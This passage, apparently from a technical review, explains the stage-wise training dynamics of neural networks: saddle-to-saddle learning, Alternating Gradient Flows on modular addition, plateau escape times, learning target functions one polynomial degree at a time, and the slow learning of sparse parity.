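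Zhang and colleagues prove that the saddle points and manifolds exist, including in deep networks and in attention with softmax. They derive the two separations heuristically, from simplified equations that hold only while the weights are small. They do not prove that training then follows a nearby manifold all the way to the next saddle, and they do not know whether their list of saddle points and manifolds is complete. If it is, then whenever training plateaus at a zero-gradient point, a narrower network could compute the current function.

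### Width, data and initialization

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations of linear networks and linear self-attention.

A linear network should barely change when hidden neurons are added, because all its neurons grow along the same directions. Adding attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the largest initial weights lie closer together when there are more random draws. For example, if the smaller unit in the table had started at 0.0099 instead of 0.008, it would have reached 0.50 by the time the larger one reached 1. The simulations confirmed both predictions.

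Making the singular values of the task equal should remove the separation between learning stages in linear networks but not in attention. The tasks had three components, whose singular values followed a power law $n^{-\kappa}$. As $\kappa$ decreased, the singular values became more alike and the plateaus shortened in both models. At $\kappa=0$, where all three are equal, the linear network kept only its initial plateau and then learned all three components in a single drop in loss. The attention model still learned in stages, which differences between singular values cannot explain.

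A third test separated the effect of small initial weights from the effect of starting near a manifold. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. These weights are far from any saddle but close to a manifold with few effective units. The loss immediately fell exponentially, then went through plateaus and drops. When the initial rank equaled the rank the task required, the loss fell exponentially with no plateau, even though the network found the low-rank solution typical of feature learning. A smooth exponential loss curve therefore does not prove that a network is in the kernel regime.

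In a less controlled test on image data, Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, starting from weights of about one millionth. For the digits 0 and 1, the singular values governing the linear network's two plateaus were 4.20 and 3.90. For 3 and 5, which look more alike, they were 4.62 and 1.38, and the plateau between the two drops in loss was longer, as expected. Each drop coincided with the growth of one more singular value of the hidden weights, while the third largest stayed near zero.

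### When the stages disappear

The stages occur only if two conditions hold, and either can fail. Training must start close to a manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs, and it must leave each saddle along a manifold with only a few more.

Large random initial weights are almost never near a manifold with few effective units, so training generally doesn't pass through a sequence of saddles. With initial weights of intermediate size, the plateaus are short and faint, but the network can still learn solutions roughly in order of increasing complexity, even when the loss curve shows hardly any stages.

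Networks with tanh activations generally violate the condition on the path. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so small weights align along one direction as they would in a linear network. But $\tanh(2z)$ is not $2\tanh(z)$, so one tanh neuron cannot replace two with proportional weights, and gradient flow does not keep the weights proportional. The dynamics therefore do not guide the network towards a saddle with one effective unit. In simulations, the theory accounted for the first drop in a tanh network's loss but could not predict what happened afterwards. With the activation $z\tanh(z)$, which is quadratic near zero, training again proceeded in stages.

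Some architectures also need only one unit to solve a task. A single attention head can solve the linear regression task in one version of linear self-attention, where one matrix replaces the separate key and query weights. Like a linear network with one output, this model has no intermediate saddle.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

The saddle-point account can also predict when the drops occur. For two-layer networks with very small initial weights, Kunin and colleagues replace gradient flow with an algorithm called Alternating Gradient Flows. It divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are near zero, and active ones, which determine the output. For each dormant neuron, it computes a utility:

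$$U_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(x;\theta)\cdot r(x)\bigr].$$

Here $f_i$ is the neuron's own output and $r$ is the error that the active neurons leave. The utility is large if the neuron's output matches what is still missing. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. All neurons start dormant.
2. Each dormant neuron independently turns towards a direction of higher utility. Its length grows at a rate that depends on its utility, but it is still too small to affect the output.
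3. The first neuron whose weights reach length one becomes active.
4. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This gives a new error and new utilities, and the algorithm returns to step 2 with the remaining dormant neurons as they were.

Steps 2 and 3 correspond to a plateau and step 4 to a drop. To predict the length of a plateau, the algorithm adds up each neuron's utility over time. If the neuron's output is a product of two small weights, its length $\lVert\theta\rVert$ obeys

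$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\lVert\theta\rVert=2U,$$

where $U$ is the utility at length one in the neuron's current direction. The neuron becomes active when the integral of $2U$ reaches $\ln(1/\lVert\theta(0)\rVert)$. If the output is a product of three or more small weights, the threshold is a power of $1/\lVert\theta(0)\rVert$ instead of a logarithm.

An active neuron can also become dormant again during step 4, so the number of active neurons doesn't have to rise at every stage, though it tends to increase over training.

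Kunin and colleagues applied the algorithm to modular addition, a task other researchers had used to study grokking. They trained the network on every pair of numbers, so the experiment doesn't test generalization. The network has two layers, and its activation function squares its input. A fixed list of $p$ numbers represents 0, and the same list shifted cyclically by $a$ places represents $a$. Given the lists for $a$ and $b$, the network has to produce the list for $a+b$ modulo $p$.

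Kunin and colleagues prove that a neuron has the highest utility when its weights form waves of a single frequency, the one with the largest coefficient in the list's Fourier transform. Such a neuron can help with addition because squaring a sum of two waves produces their product, and

$$2\cos A\cos B=\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B).$$

The term with $A+B$ is the useful one. Several neurons whose waves have the same frequency but different shifts can cancel the unwanted terms, and six are enough to reach the lowest loss possible with that frequency. The network then learns the frequency with the next largest coefficient.

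In one simulation, $p$ was 20 and the list contained three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the theory, the loss should start at 6.56 and plateau at 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero. A network with 18 neurons learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and the algorithm closely matched the network's training.

For a fixed size of the largest dormant neuron, the minimum waiting time for a frequency grows as the inverse cube of its coefficient. Halving the coefficient therefore makes the minimum wait eight times as long, whereas halving a singular value in the two-layer linear network roughly doubles the learning time. The same spread of strengths in the data can separate time scales much more widely in a nonlinear network. With the common encoding that represents each number by a single 1 among zeros, all frequencies have equal coefficients, so the initial weights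 would have to determine the order in which the network learns them.

The analysis of modular addition is not a complete proof about gradient flow, because Kunin and colleagues assume that all neurons with the same frequency become active at once, whereas the algorithm activates them one at a time. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to sequences of operations from any finite group, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, where the order of operations can matter. A two-layer network learns this task one irreducible representation at a time. Irreducible representations are the building blocks of a group's structure, and they play the role that single frequencies play in modular addition. The result assumes vanishingly small initial weights and a learning rate rescaled separately for each neuron, so it doesn't describe ordinary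 gradient descent exactly.

### Proofs for the whole sequence

A diagonal linear network is the simplest model with a full sequence of saddles:

$$f(x)=\sum_i u_i v_i x_i.$$

Each unit multiplies one input coordinate by a product of two weights, so the network computes a linear function with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is the only case in which anyone has proved the saddle-to-saddle account for all of training. Raphaël Berthier and, separately, Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion published these proofs in 2023, for the limit where the size $\alpha$ of the initial weights goes to zero.

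Pesme and Flammarion's result is an algorithm that measures time in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and, for each coefficient, adds up the negative slope of the loss over time. A coefficient stays at zero until its total reaches $1$ or $-1$. It then becomes active with the sign of that total, and the active coefficients jump to the values that minimize the loss, subject to keeping their signs.

Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the correct coefficients are 3 and 1. At the start, the negative slopes are $3+0.5=3.5$ and $1+1.5=2.5$.

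| Time, in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ | Coefficients | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.29 | 0, 0 | 6.5 |
| 0.29 to 0.67 | 3.5, 0 | 0.375 |
| after 0.67 | 3, 1 | 0 |

The total for the first coefficient reaches 1 at time $1/3.5$, or about 0.29. The coefficient then jumps to 3.5 rather than 3, because the first input also accounts for part of the second input's effect. This jump reduces the second slope from 2.5 to 0.75, so the second coefficient becomes active at 0.67 instead of 0.4. Learning one component can therefore delay another when inputs are correlated. The exact solution for linear networks excludes this interaction by assuming uncorrelated inputs.

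Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces the same sequence in this model as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. For fully connected linear networks they only conjecture a sequence, though it matched their simulations well. Existing proofs for those networks rely on the same assumptions as the exact solution. Theorists have a good understanding of how training from small random weights reaches the first saddle, but not of how it reaches later ones.

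Results for deep nonlinear networks cover separate parts of the training path. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) study networks in which multiplying all weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. They consider saddles where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small but converge in direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle of the same kind. They could not prove this step, and the full sequence of moves between saddles in deep networks remains an open problem.

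### How long the first plateau lasts in a deep network

Rawal and DeWeese's theory covers the first escape, from the saddle where the output is near zero. It allows some layers to start with small weights and others with weights of ordinary size. A simple case shows how the number of small layers determines the delay. Consider a chain with one weight per layer, of which $r$ start at the same small size $\varepsilon$. Let $\kappa$ be the product of the other weights and $\Gamma$ the correlation between input and target. While the output is small, the small weights all have the same size $w$ and obey

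$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\kappa\,\Gamma\,w^{r-1}.$$

The growth is exponential with two small layers, and with three it follows the same quadratic law as the attention heads. The table gives the time $w$ takes to reach 0.1 if $\kappa\Gamma=1$.

| Small layers $r$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ holds in deep nonlinear networks under gradient flow on the population loss. For a fixed problem, the escape time is of constant order for $r=1$, of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and of order $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$. The total depth affects only a constant factor. A ten-layer network with two small layers therefore escapes in time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, as a two-layer network does, while one with ten small layers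 takes time of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

The proof is difficult mainly because the layers of a nonlinear network don't stay exactly balanced in size as they grow, whereas those of a linear network do if they start balanced. Rawal and DeWeese derive a formula for the imbalance and show that it remains negligible until the escape, because smooth activation functions are almost linear near zero. The theorem applies to tanh and to GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, but not to ReLU. It therefore explains the first plateau of a tanh network, even though the theory of effective units fails for the later stages.

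The escape also takes longer if the linear signal in the data is weak. For centred inputs, its strength is

$$\Gamma=\bigl\lVert\mathbb{E}[y\,x]\bigr\rVert,$$

which anyone can estimate from a training set before training starts. Halving $\Gamma$ roughly doubles the escape time if the other properties of the problem stay comparable. A target can contain several strong features whose contributions to this average nearly cancel, and the network then stays on the plateau for longer. If they cancel completely, the theorem doesn't apply.

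In experiments with such targets, predictions based on $\Gamma$ differed from the measured escape times by 0.8% on average. Predictions based on summaries that added up the strengths of the features, ignoring cancellation, were off by 38% to 49%. Rawal and DeWeese also tested the theory on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so they set it using one measurement and then predicted the escape times for other initial scales and datasets. These predictions closely matched the measurements. The predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and for SGD.

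Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, can shorten the delay in a related way. Zhang and colleagues simulated four-layer networks with small initial weights in every layer. Networks with a connection past one layer learned faster than those with none, and networks with a connection past two layers learned faster still. The weights in the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others grew, so the network behaved like a shallower one.

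Rawal and DeWeese found no separate stages within the first escape. In a network with one output, all the features of the target contribute to a single direction, $\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$, and the network's linear response to them grows in fixed proportions. By the time the network has escaped, the layers that started small have grown too large for the theorem's approximations to hold. It is an open question whether the remaining nonlinear parts of the target then cause further plateaus in deep networks.

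## Learning a target one polynomial degree at a time

When a network leaves its first plateau, it may still have to learn the nonlinear parts of its target. Berthier and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a wide two-layer network learns its target in order of polynomial degree. In this canonical learning order, the network learns the constant part first, then the linear part, then the quadratic part and so on, with a plateau before each new degree. Berthier and colleagues derived the first two steps with a standard but non-rigorous method and conjectured the rest. A 2026 proof confirms those two steps and shows that the argument for the third has to change.

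### The target and the network

The target is a single-index model,

$$y=\varphi(u_*\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, $u_*$ is a hidden direction of length one, and $\varphi$ is an unknown function of one variable, called the link function. The network has to discover both the direction and the function. It computes

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x),$$

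where each vector of hidden weights $u_i$ keeps length one throughout training. The output weights $a_i$ start at random values of order one, and the factor $1/m$ keeps the wide network out of the kernel regime.

Training follows gradient flow on the population loss, except that the output weights learn $1/\varepsilon$ times as fast as the hidden weights. The theory describes what happens when $\varepsilon$ is small.

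### One squared error per degree

Hermite polynomials split a function of a Gaussian variable into parts that don't overlap. The first four are

$$\mathrm{He}_0=1,\quad \mathrm{He}_1=z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad \mathrm{He}_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

If $z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\mathrm{He}_j(z)\,\mathrm{He}_k(z)$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Ordinary powers lack this property. For example, $z^2$ overlaps with the constant 1, because its average is 1. Both the link function and the activation function have an expansion of this kind:

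$$\varphi=\sum_k\varphi_k\,\mathrm{He}_k,\qquad \sigma=\sum_k\sigma_k\,\mathrm{He}_k.$$

Let $s_i=u_i\cdot u_*$ be the alignment of neuron $i$ with the hidden direction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{He}_j(u_i\cdot x)\,\mathrm{He}_k(u_*\cdot x)\bigr]=\begin{cases}s_i^k & j=k,\\ 0 & j\ne k.\end{cases}$$

A neuron with alignment 0.1 therefore overlaps with the linear part of the target by 0.1, with the quadratic part by 0.01 and with the cubic part by 0.001. At the start of training, alignments are about $1/\sqrt d$, so the high-degree overlaps are tiny.

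The exact loss also depends on the product $u_i\cdot u_j$ for every pair of neurons. In a wide network with many inputs, the parts of $u_i$ and $u_j$ that are perpendicular to $u_*$ point in almost unrelated directions, so $u_i\cdot u_j\approx s_is_j$. Two numbers per neuron, $a_i$ and $s_i$, are then enough to describe training. For 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs, this reduces 100,100 weights to 200 numbers. The loss becomes a sum of squared errors, one for each degree:

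$$L=\tfrac12\sum_k e_k^2,\qquad e_k=\varphi_k-\frac{\sigma_k}{m}\sum_i a_is_i^k.$$

The network has learned degree $k$ when $e_k$ is close to zero. Gradient flow turns into

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{da_i}{dt}=\sum_{k\ge0}\sigma_k s_i^k\,e_k,\qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt}=a_i(1-s_i^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\sigma_k s_i^{k-1}e_k.$$

The same $a_i$ and $s_i$ appear in every $e_k$, so a change that reduces the error in one degree can increase it in another.

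### Why a small ε produces stages

The output weights change much faster than the alignments. This is a singular perturbation problem, in which a small parameter multiplies a derivative. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ would turn the first equation into an algebraic constraint, whose solutions behave quite differently from those for small positive $\varepsilon$. Berthier and colleagues used matched asymptotic expansions, a method that solves simplified equations on each time scale separately and chooses each solution's starting values to match the end of the previous one.

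When $d$ is very large, all alignments start at essentially zero. Only the constant term is then left in the first equation, and the average output weight $\bar a$ obeys

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{d\bar a}{dt}=\sigma_0(\varphi_0-\sigma_0\bar a).$$

It approaches $\varphi_0/\sigma_0$ exponentially, in a time of order $\varepsilon$. The alignments are still only of order $\varepsilon$ by then, so the network has learned the constant part and almost nothing else.

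The output weights still differ from one another, and these differences start the next stage. Writing $a$ and $s$ for one neuron's deviations from the averages, the leading terms are

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{da}{dt}=\sigma_1\varphi_1\,s,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\sigma_1\varphi_1\,a.$$

Each quantity makes the other grow, as the two weights of the single-neuron network do. Both grow like $e^{ct/\sqrt\varepsilon}$ with $c=|\sigma_1\varphi_1|$. The linear part of the output depends on the average of $as$, which begins at about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and grows at twice that rate. It reaches order one at about

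$$t=\frac{1}{4|\sigma_1\varphi_1|}\,\sqrt\varepsilon\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon.$$

The learned share of the linear part follows the same S-shaped curve as a component in a two-layer linear network. At the end of this stage, the output weights are of order $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ and the alignments of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

For a higher degree $\ell$, the conjecture treats the lower degrees as finished and keeps only the terms with $e_\ell$. While the alignments are small, the two equations then keep $s^2-\ell\varepsilon a^2$ constant. As the weights grow, $s$ therefore becomes comparable to $\sqrt\varepsilon\,a$. Learning degree $\ell$ also requires $as^\ell$ to be of order one, and the two conditions together give

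$$s\sim\varepsilon^{1/(2(\ell+1))},\qquad a\sim\varepsilon^{-\ell/(2(\ell+1))}.$$

The waiting time follows from the same equations. When the stage begins, the network has just learned degree $\ell-1$, so $as^{\ell-1}$ and $ds/dt$ are both of order one. An alignment therefore takes a time about equal to its own size, $\varepsilon^{1/(2\ell)}$, to grow appreciably. For $\ell\ge2$ the growth is faster than exponential, so the final drop is much shorter than the wait when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

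Berthier and colleagues proved these time scales for a simplified model in which the activation function has only a degree-$\ell$ term and the weights start at the sizes expected at the end of the previous stage. They did not prove that the full network passes from one stage to the next.

### The canonical learning order

Formally, the canonical learning order holds up to level $L$ if the loss passes through the predicted sequence of plateaus and drops for every degree up to $L$. Once the network has learned all degrees up to $\ell$, the loss should be $\tfrac12\sum_{k>\ell}\varphi_k^2$. The table omits constant factors from the predicted scales, except in the linear time for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, which uses the formula above with $|\sigma_1\varphi_1|=\tfrac12$.

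| Degree | Time of the drop | Length of the drop | Time if $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | Alignment afterwards | Output weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0.000001 | $\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| 1 | $\varepsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.007 | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ |
| 2 | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | 0.03 | $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ | $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ |
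| 3 | $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.10 | $\varepsilon^{1/8}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3/8}$ |
| 4 | $\varepsilon^{1/8}$ | $\varepsilon^{1/5}$ | 0.18 | $\varepsilon^{1/10}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2/5}$ |

In this scenario, as in the older saddle-point account, the network moves near a sequence of surfaces in weight space and leaves each one slowly. But simplicity is measured by polynomial degree, and the number of effective units doesn't describe the progress because even the linear stage can involve all the neurons. As in the older kernel account, the network learns low degrees first, but the learning times depend on $\varepsilon$, not $d$.

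The network builds the target from many neurons that each point only slightly towards the hidden direction $u_*$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the predicted alignments are only about 0.1 after the quadratic stage, while the output weights are about 100.

### A quadratic example

Berthier and colleagues simulated the reduced equations for ten ReLU neurons and the target

$$\varphi=\mathrm{He}_0-\mathrm{He}_1-\tfrac23\,\mathrm{He}_2.$$

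Given the coefficients, the loss should plateau at $\tfrac12(1+\tfrac49)=0.72$ after the constant stage and at $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac49=0.22$ after the linear stage, then reach 0 after the quadratic stage. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the network learned the constant, linear and quadratic parts in that order and in clearly separate phases. With $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, the order was the same but the phases were less distinct.

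For the ReLU, $\sigma_0\approx0.40$ and $\sigma_1=0.5$, so we can compute times for the first two stages. The error in the constant part shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $6.3\times10^{-6}$ units of time. For the linear stage, the leading formula gives a time of 0.0069. If the initial output weights have variance 1, the full S-shaped solution reaches its halfway point at 0.0090 and rises from 10% to 90% in 0.0044. Even with such a small $\varepsilon$, the linear drop is only moderately shorter than the wait before it.

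The plot of this simulation has a logarithmic time axis, but the linear plateau would also appear in ordinary time because growth is exponential at first. The constant stage is a simple exponential decay, so it has no slow start.

Later stages are hard to see because their times are close together on a logarithmic scale. Ignoring constant factors, when $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the cubic part comes only about three times as late as the quadratic part, and the quartic part less than twice as late as the cubic. A tenfold gap between the quadratic and cubic stages requires $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$, and a tenfold gap between the cubic and quartic stages requires $\varepsilon=10^{-24}$. Berthier and colleagues found that such simulations required too much computation, so their numerical evidence only goes up to degree two.

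They also compared the reduced equations with gradient descent on a two-layer network for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$. The loss curves were close with 10 neurons and closer with 50.

### What the 2026 proof confirms and corrects

Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study the same equations in the limit of infinite width and dimension. They prove that the network learns the constant part to a precision close to $\varepsilon$ in time of order $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For the linear part, they recover the predicted learning time, including its constant, $1/(4\sigma_1\varphi_1)$. The proof surrounds the simplified solution with a tube whose radius changes over time and shows that the true solution stays inside it. The proof assumes that all the coefficients $\sigma_k$ and $\varphi_k$ are positive,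 which excludes the ReLU and the target in the example above.

The quadratic stage is where the original heuristic fails. It ignores the constant and linear parts once the network has learned them, because their errors are then small. By the end of the linear stage, $e_0$ is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $e_1$ at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, while $e_2$ is still of order one. But the alignment, of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, multiplies these errors in the equation for the output weights:

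$$\varepsilon\,\frac{da}{dt}=\underbrace{\sigma_0e_0}_{\varepsilon^{1/2}}+\underbrace{\sigma_1s\,e_1}_{\varepsilon^{1/4}\cdot\,\varepsilon^{1/4}}+\underbrace{\sigma_2s^2e_2}_{\varepsilon^{1/2}\cdot\,1}+\cdots$$

All three terms can be equally large, so there is no reason to keep only the last one.

The predicted sizes of the weights lead to the same problem. After the linear stage, the deviations of $a$ and $s$ are proportional to each other, so their product has the same sign in nearly every neuron. If a sizeable share of neurons grew to $a\sim\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ and $s\sim\varepsilon^{1/6}$ with nothing to offset them, the average of $as$ would be of order $\varepsilon^{-1/6}$. But this average has to stay at $\varphi_1/\sigma_1$ for the network to keep the linear part it has already learned.

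Gerbelot and Mourrat replace the old approximation with one that holds the averages of $a$ and $as$ fixed by adding two time-dependent terms. They prove that the new system approximates the beginning of the quadratic stage in simplified equations that omit all higher degrees and treat the quadratic error as constant. The approximation holds until the weights reach any chosen fixed multiple of their size at the start of the stage. Learning the quadratic part would require them to grow by a factor of about $\varepsilon^{-1/12}$, which exceeds any fixed multiple when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

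In simulations with $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, the old approximation made the quadratic part start growing rapidly much too early. The new one stayed far closer to the true curve, and the agreement improved as $\varepsilon$ shrank. A small fraction of the neurons grew very large, while the rest changed in a way that preserved the constant and linear parts. Berthier and colleagues had already seen some output weights and alignments change sign during training, which is one way for neurons to compensate for others.

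The correction changes the mechanism, but in the simulations the network still learns the first three parts in the same order. The quadratic stage plausibly still begins on the time scale $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, but nobody has proved that the full network completes it on that scale. The exponents for higher degrees rest on the same heuristic that failed here.

### Coefficients that break the order

The scenario can also fail because of the target or the activation function. If $\sigma_k=0$, the network's output has no degree-$k$ part, so the loss can't fall below $\tfrac12\varphi_k^2$. This affects the ReLU, which equals $z/2+|z|/2$ and so has no odd part beyond degree one. In this model, a ReLU network can therefore learn the quadratic example but never a cubic part. Adding an adjustable offset to each neuron would remove this obstacle. If no $\sigma_k$ is zero, networks of this form can approximate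 any link function that has no abrupt jumps in value or slope, even though their hidden weights have fixed length and their neurons have no offsets.

If the target has no linear part, every term in the equation for $ds/dt$ is zero at $s=0$, so in the limit of infinite dimension the alignments never start to grow and the network learns only the constant term.

Berthier and colleagues argue heuristically that a gap at a higher degree is also likely to break the sequence. The quadratic stage normally enlarges the weights, which prepares the cubic stage. If the target has linear and cubic parts but no quadratic part, the weights stay near $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and the same rough estimate as before puts the cubic stage at a time of order one instead of $\varepsilon^{1/6}$.

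Unfavourable initial weights can prevent a network from learning the whole target, even when all the coefficients are nonzero. In the simplified model for degree $\ell$, a neuron helps if its contribution $\sigma_\ell as^\ell$ has the same sign as $\varphi_\ell$. A neuron with the wrong sign can lose its alignment altogether and play no part in later stages. If this happens to every neuron, learning stops at that degree. Berthier and colleagues found that networks with few neurons easily failed to learn some parts of the target.

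### The order of limits

The definition of the canonical learning order takes the width and the dimension to infinity before making $\varepsilon$ small. Reversing these two steps gives a different result. In a network of finite dimension $d$, the initial alignments are small but nonzero, about $1/\sqrt d$. If the output weights learn fast enough, the network can fit the target through these alignments before the hidden weights have moved, as a method with fixed random features does.

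By a rough estimate, feature learning comes too late for the linear part if $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d^2$. With the hidden weights fixed, the output weights of a very wide network learn the linear part in a time of order $\varepsilon d$, while the hidden weights need a time of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to contribute. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the canonical order therefore requires $d$ to be well above 1,000.

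The proven requirements are far more severe. Berthier and colleagues bound the difference between the loss of the actual network and that of the reduced equations, up to time $T$, by a constant times

$$\left(\frac1{\sqrt d}+\frac1{\sqrt m}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{MT(1+T)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $M$ depends on the target, the activation function and the initial weights. Gerbelot and Mourrat point out that this is informative on the relevant time scales only if width and dimension grow exponentially with $1/\varepsilon$. Even with $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the exponent is about 5,500 at $T=\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

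Simulations of networks with 10 and 50 neurons suggest that this upper bound on the error is very pessimistic. The bound also assumes a bounded activation function, so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks in those simulations. This leaves a gap between the proofs, which concern an infinite network, and the numerical evidence from finite networks.

### How many examples the network needs

Under the canonical learning order, the number of neurons SGD needs doesn't grow with $d$, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to $d$ for any degree $\ell$. Kernel methods need about $d^\ell$ examples.

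The factor $d$ comes from the step size. SGD needs steps of size about $1/d$ to control its noise, so it takes about $d$ steps to cover a fixed amount of time. Each step uses a new example, so the number of examples equals the number of steps.

For $d=1{,}000$ and a cubic target, the comparison is between a billion examples and some constant times a thousand. That constant depends on $\varepsilon$ and the required accuracy, and in the theorem it grows exponentially with a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The result supports an advantage for feature learning when $d$ is large enough, but doesn't establish one at $d=1{,}000$. The theorem also assumes that the canonical order holds at least up to the quadratic part, which the 2026 proof does not show.

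### Other inputs and more hidden directions

Assuming that all inputs have equal variance simplifies the theory, but real inputs rarely do. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026) derives a similar learning order from the input variances. An MLP is a fully connected network, and the feature ODE is a simplified set of equations for how its weights grow. When the input variances are small, the gradient for a degree-$\ell$ term contains a product of $\ell$ small factors. If every factor is 0.1, the gradients for the first three degrees are scaled by 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the network starts learning the higher-degree terms much later.

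This derivation needs a condition on the target that keeps different input coordinates from mixing during training, and even $z_1+z_2$ violates it. Still, the derivation gives another reason, besides the kernel theory, not to infer that the output weights learned faster than the hidden ones just because the network learned the target one degree at a time.

Learning by degree can also occur with several hidden directions and no separation between the learning rates of the layers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, study targets of the form

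$$f_*(x)=\sum_{j=1}^r\sigma(w_j^*\cdot x),$$

where the $r$ hidden directions are perpendicular to one another. The activation function is even, meaning that $\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$, so only even degrees occur. The output weight of each neuron is the squared length of its hidden weights, and these start at an ordinary size.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the network learns the constant part at time about $1/r$, the quadratic part at time of order one, and all degrees from four upwards together at time about $r$. For $\sigma(z)=|z|$ and 20 hidden directions, the formulas give intermediate loss levels of 3.6 and 0.45.

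The stages come from competition among neurons. Once the network has fitted the constant part, the total squared length of its hidden weights stays roughly fixed, so some weights can grow only if others shrink. During the quadratic stage, weight moves out of irrelevant directions and into the space spanned by the hidden directions. During the last stage, it moves to neurons that each point along a single hidden direction. By contrast, Berthier and colleagues predict weakly aligned neurons for a single-index target.

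The proof needs only polynomially many neurons and examples, with at least $d^3$ neurons and slightly more than $d^3$ examples. But it restricts $r$ to a narrow range that grows like a power of $\log d$, builds the target from the network's own activation function, and modifies gradient flow during a short interval. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network of 250 neurons by ordinary gradient descent on 50,000 examples, with 100 inputs and 20 hidden directions, and saw the same stages.

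## Targets that are short to describe but slow to find

If a single-index target has no linear part, the canonical learning order stops after the constant stage in infinite dimension. In finite dimension $d$, learning resumes after a plateau that gets longer as $d$ grows. Such plateaus also occur when a target depends on several inputs jointly but on none of them separately. Such a target can be short to describe and fit into a small network, yet gradient descent takes a long time to find it.

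### Sparse parity

The standard example is sparse parity. The input consists of $d$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of $k$ of them:

$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ is a hidden set of $k$ coordinates. With 50 inputs there are 19,600 sets of three, so 15 bits are enough to name one. A network with a number of neurons proportional to $k$ can compute the product. For $k=2$, two ReLU neurons and a constant are enough, because $x_1x_2=|x_1+x_2|-1$.

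A partly correct guess gives a learner no feedback. Suppose the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the guess is $x_1x_2x_4$. Their product is $x_3x_4$, which averages to zero, so a guess with two of the three variables right correlates with the label no better than one with none right. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), a learner that can only measure such averages with a constant amount of noise needs about $d^k$ measurements. But about $k\log d$ examples contain enough information to determine $S$, and if the labels have no noise, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly, because a parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2.

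These targets can be slow to learn even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a certain tensor network, a model built from small connected arrays of weights, has no spurious minimum-norm local minima when the target is the parity of all its inputs. Gradient descent still can't learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps.

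There is a weak signal in the gradient, however. Barak and colleagues calculated it for a ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, trained to make its output correlate with the label. Gradient descent pushes the weight $w_i$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1(x_1+\dots+x_d\ge 0)\bigr],$$

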